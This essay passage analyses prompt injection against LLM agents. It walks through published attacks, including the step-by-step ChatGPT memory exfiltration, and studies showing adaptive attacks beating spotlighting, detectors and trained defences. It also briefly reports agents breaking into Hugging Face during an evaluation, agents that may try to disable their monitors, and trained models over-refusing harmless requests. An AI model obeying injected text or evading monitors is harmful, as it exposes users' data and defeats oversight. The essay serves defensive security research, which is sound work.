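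The laboratories' argument does not depend on stopping every attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. Some customers successfully lie to support staff, so companies limit the refunds a worker can give. OpenAI wants builders to ask what controls they would put on a person in the same job. Its advice is close to David C's, since it recommends limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. OpenAI has also conceded that nobody is likely ever to "solve" prompt injection fully.

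The comparison with support staff is useful but understates the risk. Support workers differ, so a lie that fools one may fail with the next. But many people may use the same model, and an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to all of them.

### Whether a model can learn the boundary

A model without a built-in boundary might still be able to learn one. "Next token" describes an LLM's output, not the computation that produces it. A model could in principle track who wrote each passage and ignore a stranger's instructions. David C writes that there is a "good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix, but also that the risk "can't be mitigated". His argument supports only the first, more cautious claim.

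So far, models seem to have learned something less reliable than a boundary. Developers tag each part of a conversation with its source, such as the system prompt, the user or the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models go by these tags. Tags and writing style always match in ordinary conversations, so the researchers separated them by putting the same passages of neutral web text inside each of five tags. They then used the model's internal activity to build a measure of who the model takes the speaker to be. When the tags and the style disagreed, style had the greater effect. The model treats text that sounds like its own reasoning as its own reasoning, and gives it the same trust.

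This counts against tags as a defence, but it also shows that models represent who is speaking. They may rely on style because it identified the speaker well enough in training, in which case different training could help. General ability does not seem to be enough. In the system card for Opus 5, its published safety report, Anthropic reported attack success rates without safeguards of 29.7% against Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models, and 0.93% against the mid-range Sonnet 5.

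Training cannot yet guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection. Nobody can check a trained model the way a developer can check a parameterised query, so the evidence of its resistance is a record of failed attacks. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by emailing an assistant running on OpenClaw and Opus 4.6. All of them failed. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training is working, but he still would not recommend such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

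The arithmetic supports him. Even if the 6,000 attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 2,000 succeeds. Real attackers do not choose at random, and they can keep trying. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes benchmark results in which an attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other company.

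Developers can also set limits outside the model on what it does, instead of on what it reads. Willison described such a rule in Claude's chat product. To stop attackers from making Claude put private data into a web address and visit it, the tool that fetches pages was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. But it also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul found that a hostile site could offer Claude a series of links and work out the user's name, home city and employer from the ones Claude followed.

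Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following those links. Engineers could find and change the faulty rule as they would in any other program, without having to make Claude harder to fool. But as with the hidden text in the CV, such a rule cannot stop an attacker from distorting an answer the user relies on.

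## The view that old design principles apply if the model itself is not trusted

Anthropic fixed Claude's page-fetching tool with a limit in ordinary code outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026 and since revised, proposes designing whole agents this way. Like Pirch and colleagues, the researchers want builders to treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The model may propose any action, and a reference monitor outside the model allows or blocks each one.

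If the monitor blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, the researchers do not count the attempt as a security violation, even if the attacker fully controlled the model's output.

### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor works at the agent's action boundary, which covers every interface through which the agent can reach or change something worth protecting, such as files, commands, network connections and anything it stores for later. A security policy sets out which actions and data flows to allow. Only an authorised user, administrator or developer can set the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen its permissions.

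The trusted computing base consists of the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor. If the system also labels data to control where it may go, the labels and the code that tracks them are part of the base too. The model, most tools and whatever the tools return are outside it. Builders may divide the monitor into several checkpoints, such as one for tool calls and one for network traffic. Together, the checkpoints must check every relevant action before it happens, and the agent must not be able to bypass them.

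The trusted parts also have to withstand attacks by the model, just as a kernel has to survive any system call from a hostile program. A bad request may come from an attacker's hidden text, from the model's own error, or from an agent acting without an outsider's direction, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Parallax* (2026) likewise assumes nothing about the model's safety training and allows for an agent that tries to disable the layer checking it.

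If the policy is right, the trusted parts work, and every action goes through the monitor, then no forbidden action happens, whatever the model does. A developer could therefore switch to a new model without redoing the argument. But this guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. A policy that lets an agent email customers will also let it send them a fraudulent email, unless another rule blocks it. The researchers describe checking that a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem.

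### Eleven attacks and five principles

As evidence, the researchers took eleven attacks on agents that security specialists had published in 2024 and 2025 and compared each with five principles. Two of these, least privilege and complete mediation, are on Saltzer and Schroeder's list. Tamper resistance requires that attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base. Secure information flow requires that sensitive data does not reach untrusted places, even through a series of steps that are each permitted. The last, "human weak link", is that designers should plan for users who approve requests they don't understand and administrators who set the policy wrongly.

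The researchers found a failure of secure information flow in every case. The table shows which other principles they marked.

| System attacked | What the attack did | Other principles that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message led the assistant to hide private data in a link, and the user's click sent it to the attacker | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent | A web page led it to make its file system public | Least privilege |
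| Devin, second attack | Hostile text led it to send out secret keys | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document planted a memory that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | It changed its own settings so that the attacker's code could run | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | An uploaded file led to the theft of the user's login token | Complete mediation |
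| Command-line tools that use LLMs | The model's output contained control codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | It copied personal details from a logged-in account to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor, a code editor | A work ticket led it to reveal credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Hidden text in a code file led it to leak keys through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
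| Agents that operate a computer | A web page talked the agent into running a hostile command | Least privilege, human weak link |

### How the ChatGPT memory attack worked

Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the analysis, had reported the memory attack on his own blog, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024). ChatGPT's memories are notes about the user that it keeps and uses in later conversations. Rehberger's demonstration went as follows:

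1. A user of the Mac app asked ChatGPT to look at a website that contained hostile instructions.
2. The model followed the instructions and saved a new memory.
3. In later conversations, the memory led the model to display an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's conversation written into the image's web address.
4. The app requested the image and so delivered the conversation to the attacker. This continued in every new chat, although the user had left the website long before.

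The researchers identify three failures. Tamper resistance failed because a stranger's website could add to the memories, which were presumably a trusted record of the user's preferences. Least privilege failed because the app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't call for it. Secure information flow failed when private conversations reached an untrusted server.

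Complete mediation arguably failed too, although the researchers do not list it. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check on web addresses to stop leaks through images, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The Mac and Android apps came out later without it, so the same request was checked in one version and not in another.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024 by closing the route through which the data leaked, but websites could still plant memories. Rehberger had reported that problem separately in May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. If the model is untrusted, that classification was a mistake, because the system lacked a rule about who may write to trusted storage. The weakness has persisted in assistants with memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that outside documents could plant false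 memories in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5, though far less often with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the eleven-attack analysis, suggests protecting the memory itself by either cleaning text before the system stores it or asking the user to confirm each memory. Confirmation is easy to enforce but relies on the user reading carefully. Cleaning free text usually requires a classifier, which can make mistakes, so the security of the memory would again depend on a model's judgement.

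### How strong the evidence is

The researchers call their cases representative, but ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's blog. All eleven end in exposed data or unauthorised commands, the kinds of harm a monitor is best able to stop. An attack that only distorts the agent's answer would have been a harder test.

Deciding which principle failed also takes judgement. The paper's text lists three failures for the memory attack, but its summary table lists two. For the Cursor attack, the text lists four and the table lists two. Neither mentions the human weak link, although the Cursor attack worked only if the developer had already turned off approval requests. Secure information flow appears in every row of the table partly because the researchers use the term broadly. In one of the Devin cases, it covers accepting instructions from an unknown source as well as leaking data.

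Naming the broken rule after an attack is also easier than writing it beforehand. Anthropic had already applied the principle by requiring approval for many commands through which Claude Code could send data to unknown addresses, but it left one out, and the attack used that command.

The researchers also did not build the missing controls and repeat the attacks. They say the principles "could have prevented" the attacks, but admit that several of the suggested defences would be incomplete or get in the user's way. The cases are good evidence that real products lacked controls at points where an attack could have been stopped, but weak evidence that such controls would work without unacceptable drawbacks. Pirch and colleagues' test of a container is better evidence that they can work.

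### Where agents fit the old architecture badly

An agent takes its task from a sentence, so its policy has to change with each request. For this reason, the researchers do not claim that builders can simply copy the design of an operating system. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The policy for this task, which nobody could have written before the request, should let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, with no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session.

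If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change. The system could clear the context and work out a new policy from the new request, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to revise the policy while the context contains text from strangers. The wording of a request also may not be enough to decide what to allow. *Position: Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* notes that a command to delete user data could be a legitimate reset of a test environment or an attack on a live system.

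The origin of an instruction is also hard to establish. Agents are useful partly because they act on what they read. For example, an agent summarising issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another one and sensibly cover both. Browsers face a similar problem when a web page loads scripts from other sites, but a browser usually knows the address each script came from and can restrict what the script does. An agent has no comparably reliable way to trace a sentence in its context or restrict its effects. Passing work between agents makes this harder. As *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out, the user's intentions then exist only as text, which every agent in the chain can misread or change.

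A second LLM could act as the monitor and judge each request in context, but nobody can specify exactly what it will allow. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests and warn that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A skilled attacker would do better by searching for inputs that the monitor misjudges. Using an LLM to write the policy for a conventional monitor has a similar problem, because the LLM can make mistakes in the policy and the monitor will enforce them.

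People also state policies at a higher level than the actions a monitor checks. "Do not share sensitive data" is a reasonable rule, but the monitor may receive only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would make little sense. Conventional systems reduce this problem by enforcing each rule at a layer that has enough information to apply it. The operating system controls which files a browser can write, while the browser controls which cookies it sends to each website. Agents turn a broad request directly into low-level actions, with no such layers in between.

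As a remedy, the researchers propose translating natural-language instructions into formal rules and verifying the translation. A correct translation would allow and forbid exactly what the original instructions did in every situation the agent could reach. However, the original wording is often ambiguous, so any automatic check of the translation will be uncertain. The guarantee's first condition, that the policy is right, is therefore still not assured.

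These problems are probably much smaller for narrow agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on seven dimensions of flexibility, including who defines the workflow and whether the tools are known in advance, and concludes that more flexible agents generally give attackers more ways to get in. An agent with a fixed workflow and a few known tools is close to ordinary software, so its developer can write much of the policy beforehand. That is far harder for a general assistant that chooses its own steps and adds new tools while it works.

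### The missing security assumption

Christodorescu and colleagues also write that it is unclear what assumption a proof of an AI agent's security could rest on. A security proof shows that certain attacks will fail as long as some assumption holds. Cryptographers may assume that attackers cannot factor very large numbers, and system designers assume that attackers cannot tamper with the trusted computing base.

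A defence is hardest to prove secure when the model does part of the security work, such as recognising hostile instructions. The proof would have to assume that the model always does this correctly, but training can only make it likely. The researchers call building provable defences this way "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task".

Treating the model as untrusted solves part of this problem. A proof that a monitor enforces a given policy needs no assumption about the model, only that the trusted parts work and that nothing bypasses them. But no comparable assumption covers translating the user's words into a policy. Builders could therefore hope to prove that an agent never contacts an address outside a fixed list, but not that it never reveals anything the user would want to keep private.

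### Whether a robust model would be enough

The researchers accept that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering work and can make an agent slower or less useful. But they object to relying on the model alone. Natural language is ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user authorised. A model's behaviour can also vary from one run to the next, and even one that always gives the same output for the same input may take a forbidden action when an attacker changes the input. A monitor outside the model checks each request separately, whatever led the model to make it.

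The argument from ambiguity is the weaker of the two, because whoever writes the policy has to interpret the same ambiguous words. Still, people can inspect a written policy before the agent acts, and they can tighten it without permitting anything it used to forbid, as long as enforcement stays the same. A developer who retrains a model to resist one attack cannot be sure that it will still resist the others it resisted before.

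The benchmark results that Schneier quotes for Opus 5 contradict the researchers' claim that attackers still always appear to succeed without much more effort. But the argument for a monitor does not need such a strong claim, since even a small risk is too high if one successful attack could empty a bank account. The researchers would combine the two approaches, with models doing the planning and independent code enforcing the limits. A more robust model would still help, because it would make fewer of the harmful requests that an imperfect policy might let through.

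## Whether input validation can separate instructions from data

Much of the data in an LLM application has a strict format, and developers can validate it as they would in any other program. But free text in a CV, an email or a web page can satisfy every rule about its format and still contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

### Where validation carries over

Checks on type, size and format still work in AI applications. A recruitment site can reject any CV that is not a PDF or is longer than twenty pages. This protects the program that opens the file and stops an applicant from flooding the context window. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting input that breaks an explicit rule rather than trying to clean it up.

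Developers can also validate the arguments of a tool call. If a support agent requests a refund, the runtime can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the amount is no higher than the price paid. An attacker who has manipulated the model still has to get past these checks, because they are ordinary code that doesn't take the conversation as input. But the checks only enforce the rules developers wrote, so a customer who doesn't qualify for a refund may still get one if the amount is permitted.

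Before another program interprets a model's output, the application should treat that output as though a stranger had written it, because a stranger may have written the text that shaped it. If a web page displays the model's summary of an email, the application should escape the summary so that the browser shows any script as plain text. The application should use a parameterised query to send the model's search terms to a database. It should pass a file name to the shell as a single fixed argument, so that the shell cannot run part of the name as a command. In one of the eleven published attacks discussed earlier, a terminal executed control codes in a model's output because the application had no safeguard of this kind.

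### Why block-lists fail on prose

A block-list rejects specified content and allows everything else, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. It can work when only a few characters or words are dangerous. But as David C pointed out, a request can be phrased in endless ways in natural language, so an attacker who finds one phrase blocked can use another.

Even with a complete list of phrasings, a filter that looks only at the words could not reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from attacks, because the same sentence can be either, depending on who wrote it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account. The request is harmless when the owner of the money types it, but it is an attack when it appears in an email that the assistant is reading.

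A model can follow instructions in its data even when nobody is attacking. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email assistant told to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. One message, about a team-building event, asked its recipient to send a confirmation, and the model called the function for sending email. The message contained no malicious text for a filter to catch.

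An allow-list is safer, but it works only on data with a narrow form. The recruiter's application could accept only dates, qualifications and job titles from fixed lists, which would leave no room for a hidden sentence. This restriction would also discard most of what the candidate wrote, and reading that prose is the reason for using an LLM.

### Marking outside text

If developers cannot recognise a hostile sentence by its content, they can try to show the model where each sentence came from. Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, developed a method called spotlighting. The application alters outside text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the alteration and forbids the model to follow instructions in that text. They tested three versions:

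- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read without a separate decoder.

The test used 1,000 generated documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% when the model was summarising a document and 8.0% when it was answering questions about one. With encoding, the rates were 0% and 1.8%. The paper's main claim was that the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%.

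Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues also warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could bypass delimiting by adding their own delimiters.

A spotlighting mark, unlike a placeholder in a database query, is only more text for the model to interpret, and it may not even work by identifying the source of the text. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters. They reported that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. They therefore expected it to be weaker in some languages.

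### Training models to respect the source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second, and text from tools last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not obey an order to sell a car for a dollar.

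To create training examples with compatible instructions, the OpenAI researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to fulfil the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also used reinforcement learning to train another LLM to write instructions that would confuse the model when injected into search results.

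In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the training improved resistance by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack they had deliberately left out of the training data. It worked far better than describing the ranking in the system prompt. However, the model refused harmless requests more often in two tests that used questions resembling attacks. The researchers wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

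Ranking also depends on the runtime to label each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that a model trained this way will give more weight to any text with a privileged label, even if the label was applied by mistake. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the method by extending the ranking to five levels and giving more serious violations more weight during training.

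Other researchers have trained models to recognise two separate channels. StruQ, from 2024, fine-tunes a model to follow instructions only inside blocks enclosed by special tokens. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with similar training. In the results first reported for it, 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools to do office and travel tasks.

Zverev and colleagues measured what models lose through this kind of training. Their test set has 9,160 examples, each of which adds a small unrelated question to a task. In one, the model has to judge the sentiment of a business report that also contains a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has followed an instruction in the data. The score is the share of such questions that the model ignores when they are in the data, counting only those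 it answers when they are given as instructions.

Without special prompting or fine-tuning, nine models scored between 13% and 73% at separating instructions from data, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it was used to help write the test. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But when the question was a proper instruction, the share those models answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Much of the separation may therefore have come from following fewer instructions of any kind.

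*ASIDE* (2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model's architecture. An LLM converts each token into a list of numbers, and normally a token gets the same numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the numbers for data, so the two differ from the first layer onwards. This improved separation scores without any training aimed at safety. It partly answers David C's objection that an LLM makes no such distinction, because the model now receives one that an attacker's wording cannot change. But the later layers still have to learn how to use it, and nothing guarantees that they always will.

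### Detectors

Detectors try to catch the attack without changing the model. Most are small language models trained on examples of safe and unsafe text to classify a text as one or the other. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard work this way. Google also sells a detector, Model Armor, but has not published how it works.

Two other detectors rely on information the attacker presumably lacks. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. Its developers reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the outside text.

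### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of these early results came from fixed collections of attacks, or from automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the tests with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested twelve defences of four types:

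- changes to the prompt: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text) and RPO (which adds protective wording found by optimisation)
- training: StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers
- detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor
- secret checks: Data Sentinel and MELON

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The other ten defend against prompt injection.

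The researchers set no strict limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, and they argued that a few days of processor time is not a serious obstacle. Each automated attack proposed a text, scored the system's response, and revised the most promising attempts. One version used reinforcement learning to improve an attacking LLM over many rounds. In another, an LLM kept rewriting its best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. The researchers checked by hand that successful attacks had not merely tricked the scoring system.

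Most of the defences failed almost completely. The reported attack success rate against Spotlighting was originally below 2%, and the adaptive attack raised it above 95%. The rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel, originally reported to miss almost no attacks, failed in every case.

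AgentDojo allows a closer comparison because Nasr and colleagues also ran it without a defence. The fixed attack in the table is a template that comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is the search that rewrites earlier attempts.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
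| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model and ran the standard test could have reported a perfect score, although the adaptive attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

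PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Detectors face this trade-off because many successful attacks look like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to block them will also block real notices. Nasr and colleagues still considered detectors useful as one part of a defence because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

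The researchers say that the prompt-based defences offered no improvement over an undefended model, which is true of Gemini but not of GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger budget would have overcome GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### The human attackers

More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges, each with a set task for the agent and goal for the attacker. Participants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They did not know whether a defence was present. The researchers report that participants beat every challenge.

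People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. A large group has an advantage over a single run of a search program, so the group's higher success rate does not show that a typical person is better than the program.

Most individual submissions failed. In one MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence and 0.4% with it. MELON made success much rarer but did not stop the attackers as a group. In a spotlighting challenge, the success rate against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with the defence (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). The published rate is 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence. This is consistent with the claim that people beat every challenge only if those successes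 were too rare to show after rounding.

Both parts of the study gave attackers useful feedback. The search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which few real attackers would see. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never find out what a stranger's assistant did with it. But if the assistant is a public product, the attacker can open an account and practise on it first. The results are therefore a fair test of whether a defence withstands determined attackers, but they poorly estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed.

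The researchers left out designs in which the agent sets its plan before reading any outside text. Attacks on these designs would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios, because the text could not change the plan. The researchers noted that these designs suit only some tasks.

### The precedent in image recognition

Defences in machine learning have failed in this way before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Attackers normally find the right change by following the gradient, which indicates how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

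Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven made the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, which stopped the standard attack, but the classifier still made the same kinds of mistakes. The researchers estimated the gradient in other ways and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Against several of these defences, their attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

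Adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks against the model throughout its training, was one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient. It held up within the limits its developers had claimed, with 47% accuracy under attack. The study left out two defences with mathematical proofs. The precedent is therefore a reason to doubt defences that have passed only weak tests, but it does not show that every defence fails.

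Nasr and colleagues draw the same distinction for LLMs. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers trained models on attacks prepared in advance, whereas the image defence that survived generated new attacks throughout training. OpenAI's method for its browser agent is closer to the image defence, because it uses an attacking model that learns from each attempt. But it is less certain to work. The image researchers could limit the attacker to tiny changes in each pixel and train against the worst of them, and nobody has a comparable limit on what an attacker may write in an email.

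### What current injection rates measure

Nasr and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones against stronger attacks. In Anthropic's harder browser test, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without extra classifiers. That test uses attacks by professional testers, so its results are better evidence than a score on old templates.

Attack success rates are averages over one collection of attacks. If an application receives similar attacks, the rate gives some idea of how many will work. It does not show how long a skilled attacker would need to find one that works against the finished product.

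Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. The figures Schneier quoted for Opus 5 cover up to fifteen attempts. Against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 58 queries in the scenarios where it succeeded. A test that stopped at fifteen queries would have missed at least half of those successes. Opus 5 may be far more resistant than GPT-5 Mini, but its rate within fifteen attempts does not show what the rate would be after several hundred.

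A rate also covers only the attacker goals that were tested. A test of browser hijacking, for instance, does not measure how easily an attacker could plant false memories, the attack Pulipaka and colleagues studied. A company using a published rate should therefore check that the test's tools, attacker goals and number of tries resemble those expected for its own product.

### Why perfect separation would not be enough

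A model that never followed instructions in text marked as data would suit an application that only summarises documents, since nothing in a document should change that task. It would suit an agent less well. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an agent may have to read a web page to learn how to use a service, and then do what the page says.

Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it encountered while browsing or using tools, and listed this as something to refine. A more flexible system would have to recognise the instructions in a text and then decide which ones to follow. Conventional software can use control-flow integrity to restrict where a program's execution may go next, but agents have no equivalent rule for the instructions they find.

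An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains a criminal's account number, the agent can do what the user asked and still send the money to the criminal. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection and list it separately from prompt injection. Their examples include harmful software packages and false values in financial transactions. Input validation is useful here, because the payment tool can check the account number against a list of approved suppliers.

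Some attacks fall between the two. The text that defeated Data Sentinel redefined some of the terms, so that the model carried out the attacker's task while appearing to do the original one. Legitimate documents also define terms, and a model has to use those definitions to understand the documents.

### What would settle the question

To settle whether separation is possible, researchers would need a precise definition of it and a useful model that provably meets the definition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists both as open problems. Zverev and colleagues have proposed a definition for models that give a single reply. They treat the model *g* as taking two inputs, instructions and data. To a task *s* and some data *d* they add a short test instruction *x*, first to the data and then to the instructions:

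```
separation = average difference between g(s, x + d) and g(s + x, d)
```

If the model joins its inputs together, the two outputs are the same and the score is zero. A model that keeps its inputs separate should respond differently in the two cases, because it should follow *x* only in the second.

This score is useful for comparing models, but it is too weak to guarantee security. It averages over a chosen set of test instructions, while an attacker looks for one that works. Llama 3 scored 98.4% after fine-tuning, so it still followed some of the instructions in the data. The score also measures only whether the two outputs differ, not whether either is right.

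A stronger definition would have to cover every text an attacker could write. The comparison with databases fails here because a parameterised query lets data change the values in a command but never its structure, while the data in a summary is supposed to affect almost every word of the output. A definition would have to specify which of those effects are legitimate, and nobody has yet done this for free text. Legitimate effects on actions are easier to define. For example, a developer can require that nothing in an email changes whom the agent writes to, and can enforce this with ordinary code.

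Without a proof, the best available evidence that a defence works is a serious attempt to break it that failed. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human attackers full details of the defence. They want academic researchers to try to break their own defences and make it easy for others to try. It would also help if developers reported how many attempts the attackers made and how many ordinary tasks the protected system still completed.

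## Whether layers of defence add up

A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still stop most of the attacks that reach it, so builders often combine several imperfect safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value increases with the number of attacks it catches that the other layers miss.

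### The arithmetic of layers

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, if their misses are independent.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three safeguards for a shared reason, such as being in a language that none of the filters handles well. At least 5% of attacks will get through, however well the safeguards deal with everything else. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes this problem for two barriers. For three, the calculation is:

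```
share that gets through = c + (1 − c) × q1 × q2 × q3
```

Here *c* is the share of attacks that get past every safeguard because of a weakness they share, and each *q* is one safeguard's miss rate on the remaining attacks. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks overall, each *q* is about 5.3% and all three safeguards miss 5.01% of attacks, fifty times the rate if they were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave that rate at about 5%. Adding one that missed 10% of attacks independently of the others would cut it to 0.5%.

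Often the overlap is only partial. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for two safeguards with miss rates *p1* and *p2*:

```
joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))
```

The correlation *ρ* is zero when the misses are independent. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks and *ρ* is 0.43, 4.9% get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. The second safeguard still cuts the number that get through by about half, so it may be worth having.

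### Attackers who keep trying

As noted earlier, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. An extra layer that lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1% reduces the chance of a success within 100 attempts from 63% to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63% again. Extra layers mostly delay a successful attack, which is useful if someone notices the failed attempts and blocks the attacker.

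Real attempts are not independent. A fixed rule produces the same result for the same request, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked one. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Attackers also search for a route through every layer, whereas in an accident the weaknesses have to line up by chance. This is partly why the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, which focuses on preventing accidents, as unlikely to be enough on its own. Attackers have already bypassed complete pipelines that combine models and filters.

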